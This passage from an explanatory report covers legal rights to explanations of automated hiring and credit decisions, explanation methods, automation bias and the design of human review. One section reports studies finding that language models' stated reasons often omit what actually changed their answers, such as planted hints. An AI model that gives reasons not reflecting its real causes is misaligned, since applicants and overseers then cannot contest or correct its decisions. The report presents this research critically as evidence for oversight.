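Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK more. Austrian law supported this argument because it generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow this blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether to order full or partial disclosure, but the person should not end up with no information at all.

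The company therefore no longer has the final say, but the process can be slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the ruling in Luxembourg, and few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for that long. An organisation can avoid most of these disputes by explaining one person's result without publishing the whole model. A competitor that collected thousands of individual explanations could still work out much of a simple scorecard.

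### Rights to an explanation in other laws

Article 86 of the AI Act can apply even when a decision is only partly automated. In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR and AI Act*, Douglas (2025) quotes the article's central requirement, which is "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements. The article covers significant decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, if the person affected considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. All 2,000 of the employer's rejected applicants could therefore qualify. For the 500 whose files the reviewers opened, the employer would also have to explain how the reviewers assessed the file, if their assessment was a main element of the decision.

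Article 86 appears to be in force, but its start date is open to dispute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, although the 2026 amendment postponed some provisions, including the first three sections of Chapter III. The timeline does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed to December 2027, and a deployer could argue that no system meets the definition until then. An employer that prepares explanations now does not have to rely on that argument.

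SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post on recent law and research, describes a newer right for borrowers in the EU under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves any automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. The lender has this duty even if an employee makes the final decision.

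The United States began requiring lenders to give reasons much earlier, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that citing internal policies or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is insufficient.

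The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, gives its official interpretation in *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender's reasons must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. However, the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The applicant might not learn whether the problem was too short a stay, a missing record or somebody else's address.

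Under the official interpretation of the lending regulation, US lenders must still give accurate reasons for refusing credit, even though the CFPB has withdrawn two circulars on the subject. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. One concerned complex algorithms. In the other, the CFPB told lenders using AI not to pick reasons from its sample checklist if those reasons did not accurately describe why they had refused credit.

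The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. The law firm Cooley lists three changes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, which concern discrimination and special lending programmes, not notices of refusal. Another law firm, Hudson Cook, says the notice requirements "remain fully intact". These requirements apply only to credit, so they don't help a rejected job applicant.

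The Colorado General Assembly's act covers both jobs and loans. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the deployer must describe in plain language the decision and the tool's role in it. It must also explain the person's rights to correct data and seek human review, and provide a simple way to request more information, such as the tool's name, version and developer and the types and sources of the data. The deployer may withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it has done so. Unlike in the EU, a court or regulator doesn't have to decide first.

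The statute doesn't expressly require organisations to give reasons for the outcome. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes draft rules from August 2026 that would require the principal reasons and disallow vague references to "internal policies". PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state had adopted its rules by 2 December and that they also cover decisions about existing loans and debts. A lender that already sends the federal notice doesn't need to send another if that notice also contains what Colorado requires.

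| Law | Decisions covered | What the person receives | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Solely automated significant decisions | The procedure and principles actually applied | On request |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant adverse decisions based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation, including the logic and risks | On request |
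| US Regulation B | Credit refusals and other adverse credit decisions | Specific principal reasons, or how to get them | Usually within 30 days of a complete application |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Adverse significant decisions that a tool materially influenced | The decision and the tool's role in plain language, with routes to more information | Within 30 days of the decision |

### One refusal explained in three ways

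None of these laws requires a particular technical method. Suppose a lender uses a scorecard with three factors and refuses everyone who scores below 560. The average applicant scores 595, and each factor adds or subtracts points depending on how an applicant compares with the average applicant.

| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Average applicant | 595 |
| Missed payments | −45 |
| Short address history | −20 |
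| Higher income | +10 |
| This applicant's score | 540 |
| Cut-off | 560 |

The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with a benchmark and lists the factors on which she fell short, from the largest shortfall to the smallest. When the benchmark is the average applicant, missed payments come first, with a shortfall of 45 points, and address history comes second, with 20. Her income is not a reason for the refusal because it raised her score.

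The CFPB accepts both this benchmark and a comparison with applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off. The choice between them can change the order of the reasons. Suppose applicants who just pass lose an average of 30 points for missed payments, none for address history and 5 for income, which brings them to exactly 560. Our applicant is 15 points behind them on missed payments and 20 behind on address history, so address history now comes first. The letter would mention both factors anyway because there are only two, but if she had ten negative factors, the benchmark could determine which four the letter mentions.

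A **counterfactual explanation** describes a change that would have led to a different decision. The lender chooses which inputs to vary, searches for a small change that would raise the applicant's score to the cut-off, and runs the scorecard again to confirm the result. This applicant is 20 points short. Without the address deduction, she would score 560 and get the loan. Removing the deduction for missed payments instead would also get her the loan, with a score of 585.

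**Shapley values.** This method comes from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Here the factors are the members, and the method divides the gap between the applicant's score and the average. The lender starts at 595 and brings in the applicant's own factors one at a time, noting how much each changes the score. It repeats this for every possible order and takes the average change for each factor. In symbols, the Shapley value of factor *i* is:

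φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

N is the full set of factors and n is their number, here three. S is a group of factors that the lender has already brought in, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is the score at that point. The last bracket is the change in score when factor *i* joins the group. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly that group comes before factor *i*.

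A scorecard adds its points, so their order makes no difference. The Shapley values are −45, −20 and +10, which sum to −55, the gap between 595 and 540.

The Shapley values change if the lender explains the refusal instead of the score. Let v be 1 for a score that passes and 0 for one that doesn't. The average applicant passes but this applicant does not, so the values must sum to −1. Missed payments turn a pass into a refusal in five of the six possible orders, and the address history does so in two. The higher income turns a refusal back into a pass in one. The values are therefore −5/6, −2/6 and +1/6. A lender that reports them should say whether it is explaining the score or the decision.

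| Method | Question | Answer for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked reasons | On which factors did she fall furthest short? | Missed payments, then address history, compared with the average |
| Counterfactual explanation | What would have led to a different decision? | No address deduction (560) or no deduction for missed payments (585) |
| Shapley values | How much did each factor move her score from the average? | Missed payments −45, address history −20, income +10 |

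All three answers are correct, but they could lead her to do different things. If the letter lists missed payments first, she may spend a month disputing them with her bank. But if she has lived at the same address for six years and the lender's record is out of date, correcting it would get her the loan at once.

### How a correct-looking explanation can mislead

Inputs often overlap. Suppose the lender replaces address history with two factors, time at the current address and time on the electoral register, and each takes off 10 points. Both now look minor, because removing either deduction leaves the applicant at 550. A search that changes one factor at a time would no longer find that her address could have decided the outcome, even though a single outdated address may have caused both deductions and correcting it would remove both.

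Overlapping inputs are also a problem for Shapley values, because the lender has to assume values for the factors it has not yet brought in. If it takes them from randomly chosen applicants, it can create impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years at one address. If it uses only applicants who resemble this one, a factor can get a nonzero value even though the model never uses it. For example, if young applicants tend to have short address histories, knowing that someone is young lowers their expected score, so age gets a negative value although it isn't on the scorecard. An American lender that reported age as a reason on this basis would break the rule that reasons relate only to factors actually scored.

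A lender can explain a refusal with a counterfactual, which describes a change that would have led to approval, but it has to choose which change to describe. An applicant could have been approved with a longer address history, fewer missed payments or a higher income. If the lender mentions only income, she may not check whether her address or payment records are wrong. It would be safer to give a counterfactual for each factor that significantly lowered her score, along with the data used to assess it.

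Some counterfactuals are true but useless as advice. If the applicant has lived at her address for 8 months and the deduction ends after three years, she can only wait another 28 months, and the lender may have replaced the scorecard by then. She also can't undo a payment she really missed. Advice on improving her chances should leave out changes that nobody can make, but an explanation of the refusal should still include these facts, because she can challenge them if they are wrong or argue that they should not count.

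The most serious failure is an explanation that does not match what the system did, as appears to have happened to CK. The same failure can occur when a person only confirms the system's output. In June, a reviewer at the invented employer rejects an applicant in 20 seconds, then picks "insufficient experience" from a menu because the form requires a reason. The reason looks like a human judgement, but the reviewer never read about the applicant's experience.

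In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires a lender's reasons for refusing credit to come from the stage that the applicant failed. If a score led to the refusal, the reasons must be factors in the score. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and an employee then refused the loan, the reasons must be things the employee reviewed. If the score was inconclusive and an employee reviewed the file and decided, the reasons must come from both the score and the employee's review. An organisation can follow such a rule only if its records show what the system and the employee each contributed.

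### Reasons written by a language model

An employer that screens applicants with a language model can ask the model to give its reasons. The answer may be fluent and specific, but it is generated text, not a record of how the model reached its recommendation. Researchers test whether stated reasons reflect the real causes by changing part of the input, seeing whether the output changes, and checking whether the stated reasons mention the part they changed.

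In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' explanations reflect what influenced their answers. In one test, they gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, but almost never mentioned the pattern in their step-by-step explanations. In a test on social stereotypes, models justified stereotyped answers by citing other details in the question.

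Later models that write out long reasoning before they answer did better, but still poorly. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

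Developers have since replaced all these models, and multiple-choice questions with planted hints are quite different from job applications, so the percentages are weak evidence about a screening tool in late 2026. But the results show that a model's plausible explanation can leave out something that changed its answer. An employer therefore needs evidence that a model's stated reasons are the real ones before presenting them that way.

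The employer can run the same kind of test on its own tool. It could take 200 past applications, change only the applicant's name or postcode, and compare the recommendations. If some recommendations change while the stated reasons still cite only experience, the employer knows that the reasons are incomplete. The test can only detect the influence of details that someone thought to vary, so unchanged recommendations do not prove that the reasons are complete.

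### Complex models and the case for simpler ones

Douglas, a biomedical ethicist, thinks the right to an explanation is feasible only when people can follow the model itself. With a decision tree, a lender can trace the path from income and credit history to the result. For more complex models, developers use methods such as Shapley values, or LIME, which fits a simple model to approximate how the complex one behaves around a single case. He argues that these methods only approximate how the model works, so their explanations may be wrong or inspire misplaced trust, and are too unreliable for identifying or overturning unfair decisions.

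The objection is strongest against claims about how a model reached a decision and weaker against counterfactuals, which a lender can test on the actual model. If the lender changes the address history, runs the model again and gets an approval, it has shown that a different address history would have changed the decision, however complicated the model is. A counterfactual doesn't describe the whole procedure, but the Court of Justice did not ask for every step.

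People can also be wrong about their own reasons. The pilots whom Mosier and colleagues tested recalled seeing cues that had never appeared. It would be inconsistent to reject every imperfect explanation of a model while accepting whatever a loan officer wrote on a form. But the two kinds of explanation need different checks, because an applicant can ask a loan officer follow-up questions, and a lender can't rerun the officer's judgement with one fact changed, as it could with a model.

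Even a perfectly accurate explanation of a model doesn't show that the decision was right. SmarterArticles reports that three researchers in Germany argue that the most popular explanation methods, by their mathematical nature, cannot show people whether a decision about them was wrong. The scorecard, for example, deducts 45 points for missed payments whether the applicant missed them or the credit agency confused her with someone else. The explanation is useful because she knows which is true, and the model lacks that information.

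A simpler model removes much of the uncertainty about what happened. The applicant can add up the scorecard herself, and if she proves that her address record is wrong, the lender can calculate the new score immediately. Douglas concludes that organisations should fully automate decisions only with models that people can interpret. He would also not automate predictions that depend partly on people's own choices, such as whether an applicant will default on a car loan, which would exclude even the three-factor scorecard.

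The usual objection to simpler models is that they are less accurate, and Douglas accepts that there is often a trade-off. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) disputes this for data with meaningful, well-organised variables, which lenders typically have. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool that American courts use. Her argument applies less readily to medical images or free-text CVs, because a few simple rules can't easily replace a model that has to extract the relevant features first.

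The organisation should measure any difference in accuracy. Suppose a scorecard gets 1,000 of 10,000 loan decisions wrong and a complex model gets 900 wrong. The scorecard ends up with fewer wrong decisions only if its clearer explanations help people correct more than 100 additional mistakes. That is hard to achieve, because applicants contest only refusals, and British employers told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely query a decision. If the two models perform about equally well, however, the lender has little reason to choose the one it can't explain.

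The case for simple models is therefore strongest for structured data and significant decisions. It would be reasonable to expect an organisation to build a simple model first and show how much less accurate it is than a more complex one. A provider's claim that its system is "too advanced" to explain does not replace this comparison.

### A check for regulators

A regulator can test an explanation without first settling what it means to understand a complex model. It can ask whether the person could tell from the explanation what to correct or contest. The lender might have sent the refused applicant any of these letters:

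| Explanation | Could she tell what to correct or contest? |
|---|---|
| "You did not reach our qualifying score." | No. She does not know what the lender considered. |
| A full printout of the scoring formula | Probably not, unless she can work through it and has her own data. |
| "Missed payments; length of residence." | Partly. She knows which records to check, but not what they contain. |
| "You scored 540 and needed 560. We deducted 45 points for two missed payments in 2025, and 20 because our records show 8 months at your current address. Without the address deduction, you would have reached 560." | Yes. She can check both facts, and knows that correcting the address alone would be enough. |

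The third letter may well satisfy American credit rules, so an explanation can comply with a law and still fail this check. The fourth letter would be even better if it named the source of each record and told her where to send a correction.

Lawyers and data scientists are poor judges of whether an ordinary applicant would understand a lender's decision letter. A regulator could instead ask 50 members of the public to act as the applicant. Each would get the letter and a short account of the applicant's real circumstances, which would differ in one detail. For example, the account might say the applicant has lived at an address for six years, while the letter shows that the lender recorded eight months. If only 10 of the 50 can identify what to challenge, the lender should rewrite the letter.

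A clear letter can still be false, so the regulator needs access to the system. The regulator can then enter the original application, confirm the score of 540, remove the address deduction and run the system again. If the new score isn't 560, the letter doesn't accurately explain the lender's decision.

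## Designing a human review that can change the outcome

A clear explanation can help a rejected applicant prove that the employer made a mistake, but by then the job may have gone to someone else. A reviewer can correct the same mistake before the rejection email goes out, but only with enough time and information to notice it and an employer that accepts corrections. In June the invented employer's two reviewers had formal authority over every recommended rejection but did not open most of the files.

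### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the employer's tool, the provider might design the screen to show the applicant's file before the recommendation. It might also specify a daily limit on cases per reviewer for the employer to apply.

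The provider must also enable the people who oversee the system to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. They must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system safely. Article 14 requires all this only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

The act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply to hiring or lending, and EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities from it.

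Under Article 26, as described on the European Commission's page, the deployer (here, the employer) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. But the employer remains free to organise its own staff, and Article 26 sets no standard for how long a reviewer should spend on a file or how many mistakes they should catch.

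Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, points out that the GDPR sets no quality requirements for the people who intervene in automated decisions, and that the person affected has no influence over who intervenes. She wants organisations to set standards for these reviewers and assess their performance in the impact assessments the GDPR already requires.

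The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, eight months later than for hiring tools.

### The clause on automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise it for placing the duty on the provider, when the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect how much staff rely on a system. A provider might therefore put a warning in the manual and consider its duty done, even if the deployer expects staff to close each case in 20 seconds.

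Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so they think a warning that changes nobody's behaviour is not enough. They also argue that deployers share the duty wherever they control the causes of the bias, although Article 26 doesn't mention it. Skitka's flight experiment gives some support for expecting more than a warning, because the students who followed the faulty aid had been warned.

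The clause is also hard to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind and a single decision rarely proves bias. People often disagree about the right answer, too. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system that selects 30% of women and 40% of men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's own fairness threshold of 80%, yet the employer's staff may look at the candidates and judge the selection fair. Courts would probably have to rely on experts who examine the conditions of review, including the time stamps on decisions. Such an expert could use the hypothetical employer's June log as evidence.

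Laux and Ruschemeier also worry about overcorrection. A provider that wants to show it has dealt with automation bias may fill the screen with doubts about the system's reliability. Reviewers would then reverse sound outputs more often, to the detriment of the deployer and sometimes of the people affected. They suggest that the technical standards for the act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, including their tendency to reject good advice. They describe testing each oversight arrangement for bias as a possible "gold standard", but expect legislators to find it too costly to require everywhere.

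Laux and Ruschemeier argue, based on the *SCHUFA* ruling, that an employer that satisfies both articles may still be making solely automated decisions under the GDPR. A reviewer who understands automation bias can still confirm nearly everything the system recommends.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

The AI Act lists what overseers must be able to do, but a more general test is useful for judging a particular workplace. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat oversight mainly as a way to reduce risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if four conditions hold.

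The person needs the power to intervene, meaning they can take an action that would change the result. A stop button that doesn't work fails this condition, and so does an appeal form that nobody reads. The person also needs enough information to recognise a problem and know what to do about it.

Sterz and colleagues call the third condition self-control, and the EDPS calls it agency. The person must be able to choose a course of action and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted, or whose work is so dull that their attention inevitably drifts, lacks this ability. The EDPS adds that staff have agency only if they don't fear consequences from their employer for overriding the system.

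Finally, the person needs fitting intentions: they must want to reduce the risk. Even a well-meaning person can lack them if the job sets conflicting goals. The EDPS reports that staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but management's targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where a manager has to invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the tool's ranking. If the only way to correct it is to invite people with lower scores, the manager cannot fully do both.

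These conditions come from philosophical and legal argument, backed by research in psychology. Sterz and colleagues don't say how much of each condition is enough, which they consider a strength because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. But without thresholds, an organisation can't use the conditions to certify itself.

Recent studies suggest that the conditions affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with a simulated drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links the conditions to the design of the reviewer's job. On this view, stimulating work and some autonomy help reviewers stay attentive, and a satisfying job makes them more likely to want to do it well.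 Confirming a thousand rejections a month offers reviewers little stimulation, autonomy or satisfaction.

### Why Polish advisers rarely overruled the computer

Poland is a good test of the four conditions because its job centres explicitly allowed staff to overrule a computer. From 2014 to 2019, the centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help each person could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that the system used 24 pieces of data, eight from registration and the rest from an interview. For example, an adviser asked about the main obstacle to returning to work, then matched the answer to one of 22 options on the screen.

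In 2018 HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reported that 2% of unemployed people were in the first category, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. The first was for people likely to find work quickly, and the second received most of the resources. The third was for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little. Someone put in the wrong category could therefore miss out on training or a subsidised job.

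Advisers could accept or reject the category the computer assigned. According to AlgorithmWatch, early statistics indicated that they rejected it in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider the result in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

Advisers could override the computer's category on screen, but in practice their power to do so was limited. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities, according to the EDPS. Advisers also lacked information, since they had little training, no clear guidelines on when to override, and a display that made it hard to judge whether a category suited the person in front of them. Their workloads and fear of repercussions limited their agency. There is less evidence about their intentions, but the labour ministry wanted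 advisers to have the final say and decisions to be more standardised. Advisers who took standardisation seriously had a reason to leave the computer's category unchanged.

The job centres' own opinions make it hard to believe that staff rarely overrode the computer because it was nearly always right. AlgorithmWatch reports that in a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Poland's state auditors found that it could lead to discrimination, partly because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be put in the third category. These findings don't show how many people were put in the wrong category, but staff who trusted the system in 99% of cases would hardly have judged it so harshly.

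The 1% may also understate the advisers' influence. An adviser could change the category by choosing a different option for an answer before the computer did the calculation, and the statistics would show no override. In many offices the computer's result effectively settled the category, while in others it was one part of a wider assessment. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of these job centres, attributes the way staff oversaw the system to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. A warning about automation bias would have addressed little of this, because advisers often had doubts but couldn't safely act on them.

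Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 because the government, not parliament, had decided which data it used. The government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

### Choosing which cases to review

An organisation that can't give every case a proper review may have people review some cases and leave the rest to the system. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a hiring tool could set aside obviously fair evaluations so that reviewers have fewer cases to read. This should help if the selection is good, but if the tool sets aside an unfair evaluation by mistake, nobody reads that file.

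Conformal prediction is one way to select cases for human review. The system produces a set of possible answers that includes the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set contains only "reject", the system decides, and if it contains both "reject" and "interview", a person chooses. Sterz and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more accurate on certain tasks when they had to choose from such a set. However, the 95% is an average across all cases, so the set could include the right answer 97% of the time for ordinary careers and 70% of the time for unusual ones and still meet the guarantee, if unusual careers are rare enough.

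Organisations can monitor a system by sampling, where reviewers check a subset of decisions after the system has made them. This can reveal a pattern of errors without much work, but the EDPS warns that harm may already have happened and that people outside the sample get no correction. Sampling therefore cannot replace a review that each applicant needs before a decision takes effect. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

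Any selection also has a legal cost, because applicants whose cases go straight through receive a solely automated decision.

### Deciding before seeing the output

To reduce anchoring, an organisation can have reviewers record their own decision before the system reveals its recommendation. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, suggests that doctors may follow wrong advice, whether it is labelled as coming from an AI or a human, because they have not formed their own opinion first rather than because they defer to a machine.

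In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this approach and two other designs that force people to think. Their 199 participants had to replace an ingredient to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some made a choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The staff who most need such a design may also benefit least from it, because the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

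People who form an opinion first can still be swayed by advice. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues had already judged each image on their own, and the AI still influenced their final estimates. People may also stick to a first decision that was wrong. The strongest reason to record the first decision is that the organisation can then see how often the output changed someone's mind, and in which direction.

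At the invented employer, reviewers would know the tool's recommendation even if it were hidden, because they receive only the files that the tool recommends rejecting. To conceal the recommendation, the employer would have to mix in applicants whom the tool recommends sending forward, which would give reviewers more files to read in the same number of hours.

### Confidence scores and explanations

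A confidence score can direct a reviewer's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. The EDPS recommends showing one, but the evidence Sterz and colleagues review on such scores is inconsistent. A score helps only if it is accurate. Of 100 rejections that the tool labels 90% certain, about 90 should be right, and the employer should check this separately for different groups of applicants. Mishra and colleagues found in their used-car experiment that even a meaningless signal can persuade people.

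Explanations have a similarly mixed record. In a 2021 study, Jacobs and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for fictional patients, sometimes with a recommendation from a machine-learning system. The EDPS reports that accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Barot adds that, overall, clinicians performed about equally well with and without recommendations, and worse than the system alone in both cases. Clinicians who knew more about machine learning were less likely to follow the recommendations, whether right or wrong.

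Bansal and colleagues (2021) also found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether or not it was correct. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance in maze puzzles when the puzzle was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. They also found that people relied on the AI less when they stood to gain more from a right answer.

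These results are compatible if an explanation's usefulness depends on how easily a person can check it, rather than how easily they can read it. Someone can trace a highlighted path through a maze and see that it hits a wall. A clinician who reads that a drug suits a patient because of two symptoms knows the system's reason, but still has to work out whether the drug is right. The employer's tool should therefore show a reviewer more than "insufficient experience". It could show that it counted 14 months of relevant work where the job requires 24, and link to the lines of the CV it used. A reviewer could then quickly notice that it had missed a job listed on the second page.

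### Time, written reasons and second readers

All of these designs take time. Barot cites research in which very short deliberation led people to follow the algorithm closely. But more time doesn't always produce better decisions, because a reviewer who doesn't know the relevant rules will still miss errors that depend on them. An organisation needs to give reviewers both time and training.

Many forms require a written reason only when a reviewer disagrees with the system. Sterz and colleagues warn that staff may then accept an output they doubt to avoid filing a report. Beck and colleagues saw a similar effect when workers had to type a correction. An employer can remove this difference by requiring a one-sentence reason for every decision, whether the reviewer confirms or overturns the recommendation. This suggestion rests on these findings about unequal effort, not on a trial of requiring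 reasons for both choices. The requirement fails if reviewers can pick a stock phrase, so the sentence should cite something in the file.

A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed. The EDPS distinguishes between a sequential check, in which the second person sees the first person's decision, and a parallel one, in which neither knows what the other decided. A sequential check takes fewer resources but lets the first decision influence the second. Even a parallel check is not fully independent if both people see the same recommendation. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that an automated aid did not flag.

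Reading every file twice would leave the employer's reviewers 4.5 minutes per reading. It makes more sense to save the second reading for doubtful cases, and to hide the tool's recommendation and the first reviewer's decision from the second reviewer.

### Whether adding a person improves decisions

The best test of human review is whether decisions are better with it than without it. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023.

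On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. The loss was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which is usually considered small. The combination tended to do worse than the better one alone in decision tasks, and did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone, but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own.

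The systems in these experiments are now several years old. Newer models outperform people at more tasks, so human involvement may lower accuracy more often. The averages also cover very different tasks and ways of working, and a well-designed review might do better than a typical experiment.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that oversight might achieve. A person can take over when the system fails, detect and correct its errors, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. The paper calls the third synergy and describes it as the most demanding. The meta-analysis measured synergy, but an organisation may value a reviewer who corrects serious errors even without synergy.

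Suppose the employer's reviewers reverse 80 of the 200 wrong rejections, but also 120 sound ones. The number of mistakes rises from 200 to 240, and accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. However, 80 suitable people get a chance at the job, and the 120 needless reversals mainly mean extra screening or interviews for the firm. The employer should decide how to weigh the two kinds of mistake before it looks at the results, because that determines whether the review is worth having.

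That argument depends on reviewers correcting the errors that matter most, and the evidence on discrimination is discouraging. In a Joint Research Centre experiment with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul et al., 2025), participants did not favour a fair system's recommendations over an unfair one's.

If staff follow a fair and an unfair system equally, the unfair system's bias passes into their decisions. Which system the employer chooses then affects fairness more than whether a person reviews the output. The EDPS adds that the professionals tended to put their company's interests first even when the company had not stated them. An employer that wants reviewers to correct unfair rejections therefore has to tell them so, explain when they should override the tool, and make sure nobody suffers for doing it.

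### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Evidence of this kind led Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, to reject human oversight as the main way to regulate these systems. He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then make matters worse by making a flawed system look safe. An agency can adopt an algorithm it would not trust alone by promising that a person will check the results, and both the vendor and the agency can avoid accountability for any harm the algorithm causes.

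Green proposes "institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve that justification. Under this proposal, Poland's job centres would have had to show, before 2014, that busy advisers could recognise a wrong category and would change it.

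Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They cite cases in which operators identified a system's errors, and research that found ways to help them do it. If organisations removed reviewers because many reviews are poor, applicants would also lose the good reviews.

This reply shows that oversight can work, which is largely compatible with Green's view that an agency should have to show that its own oversight does. Most of the good results come from particular designs and tasks, so an employer can't assume that it will get them in its own office. Green's demand for evidence before adoption is reasonable for any significant decision, including those of private firms. His second stage, democratic approval, fits public agencies much better than an employer choosing a screening tool. A works council or union could review the evidence about a tool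 used on existing staff, but job applicants rarely have anyone to represent them.

### Redesigning the employer's review

The employer can start by working out what a reviewer can do in 9 minutes per case. A reviewer might spend 5 minutes reading the file, 2 recording a decision and a reason, and 1 comparing that decision with the tool's recommendation, which leaves 1 minute spare. That is enough time to read an ordinary file carefully once, but not to call the applicant or get a second opinion.

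If a thorough reading takes 20 minutes, the reviewers' 18,000 minutes would cover 900 of the 2,000 recommended rejections. To compare the options, assume that reviewers catch 40% of the wrong rejections they read when they spend 9 minutes on each case, and 80% when they spend 20.

| Arrangement | Wrong rejections in the reviewed files | Wrong rejections caught |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 files, 9 minutes each | 200 | 80 |
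| 900 files chosen at random, 20 minutes each | 90 | 72 |
| 900 files chosen by a good selection rule, 20 minutes each | 150 | 120 |

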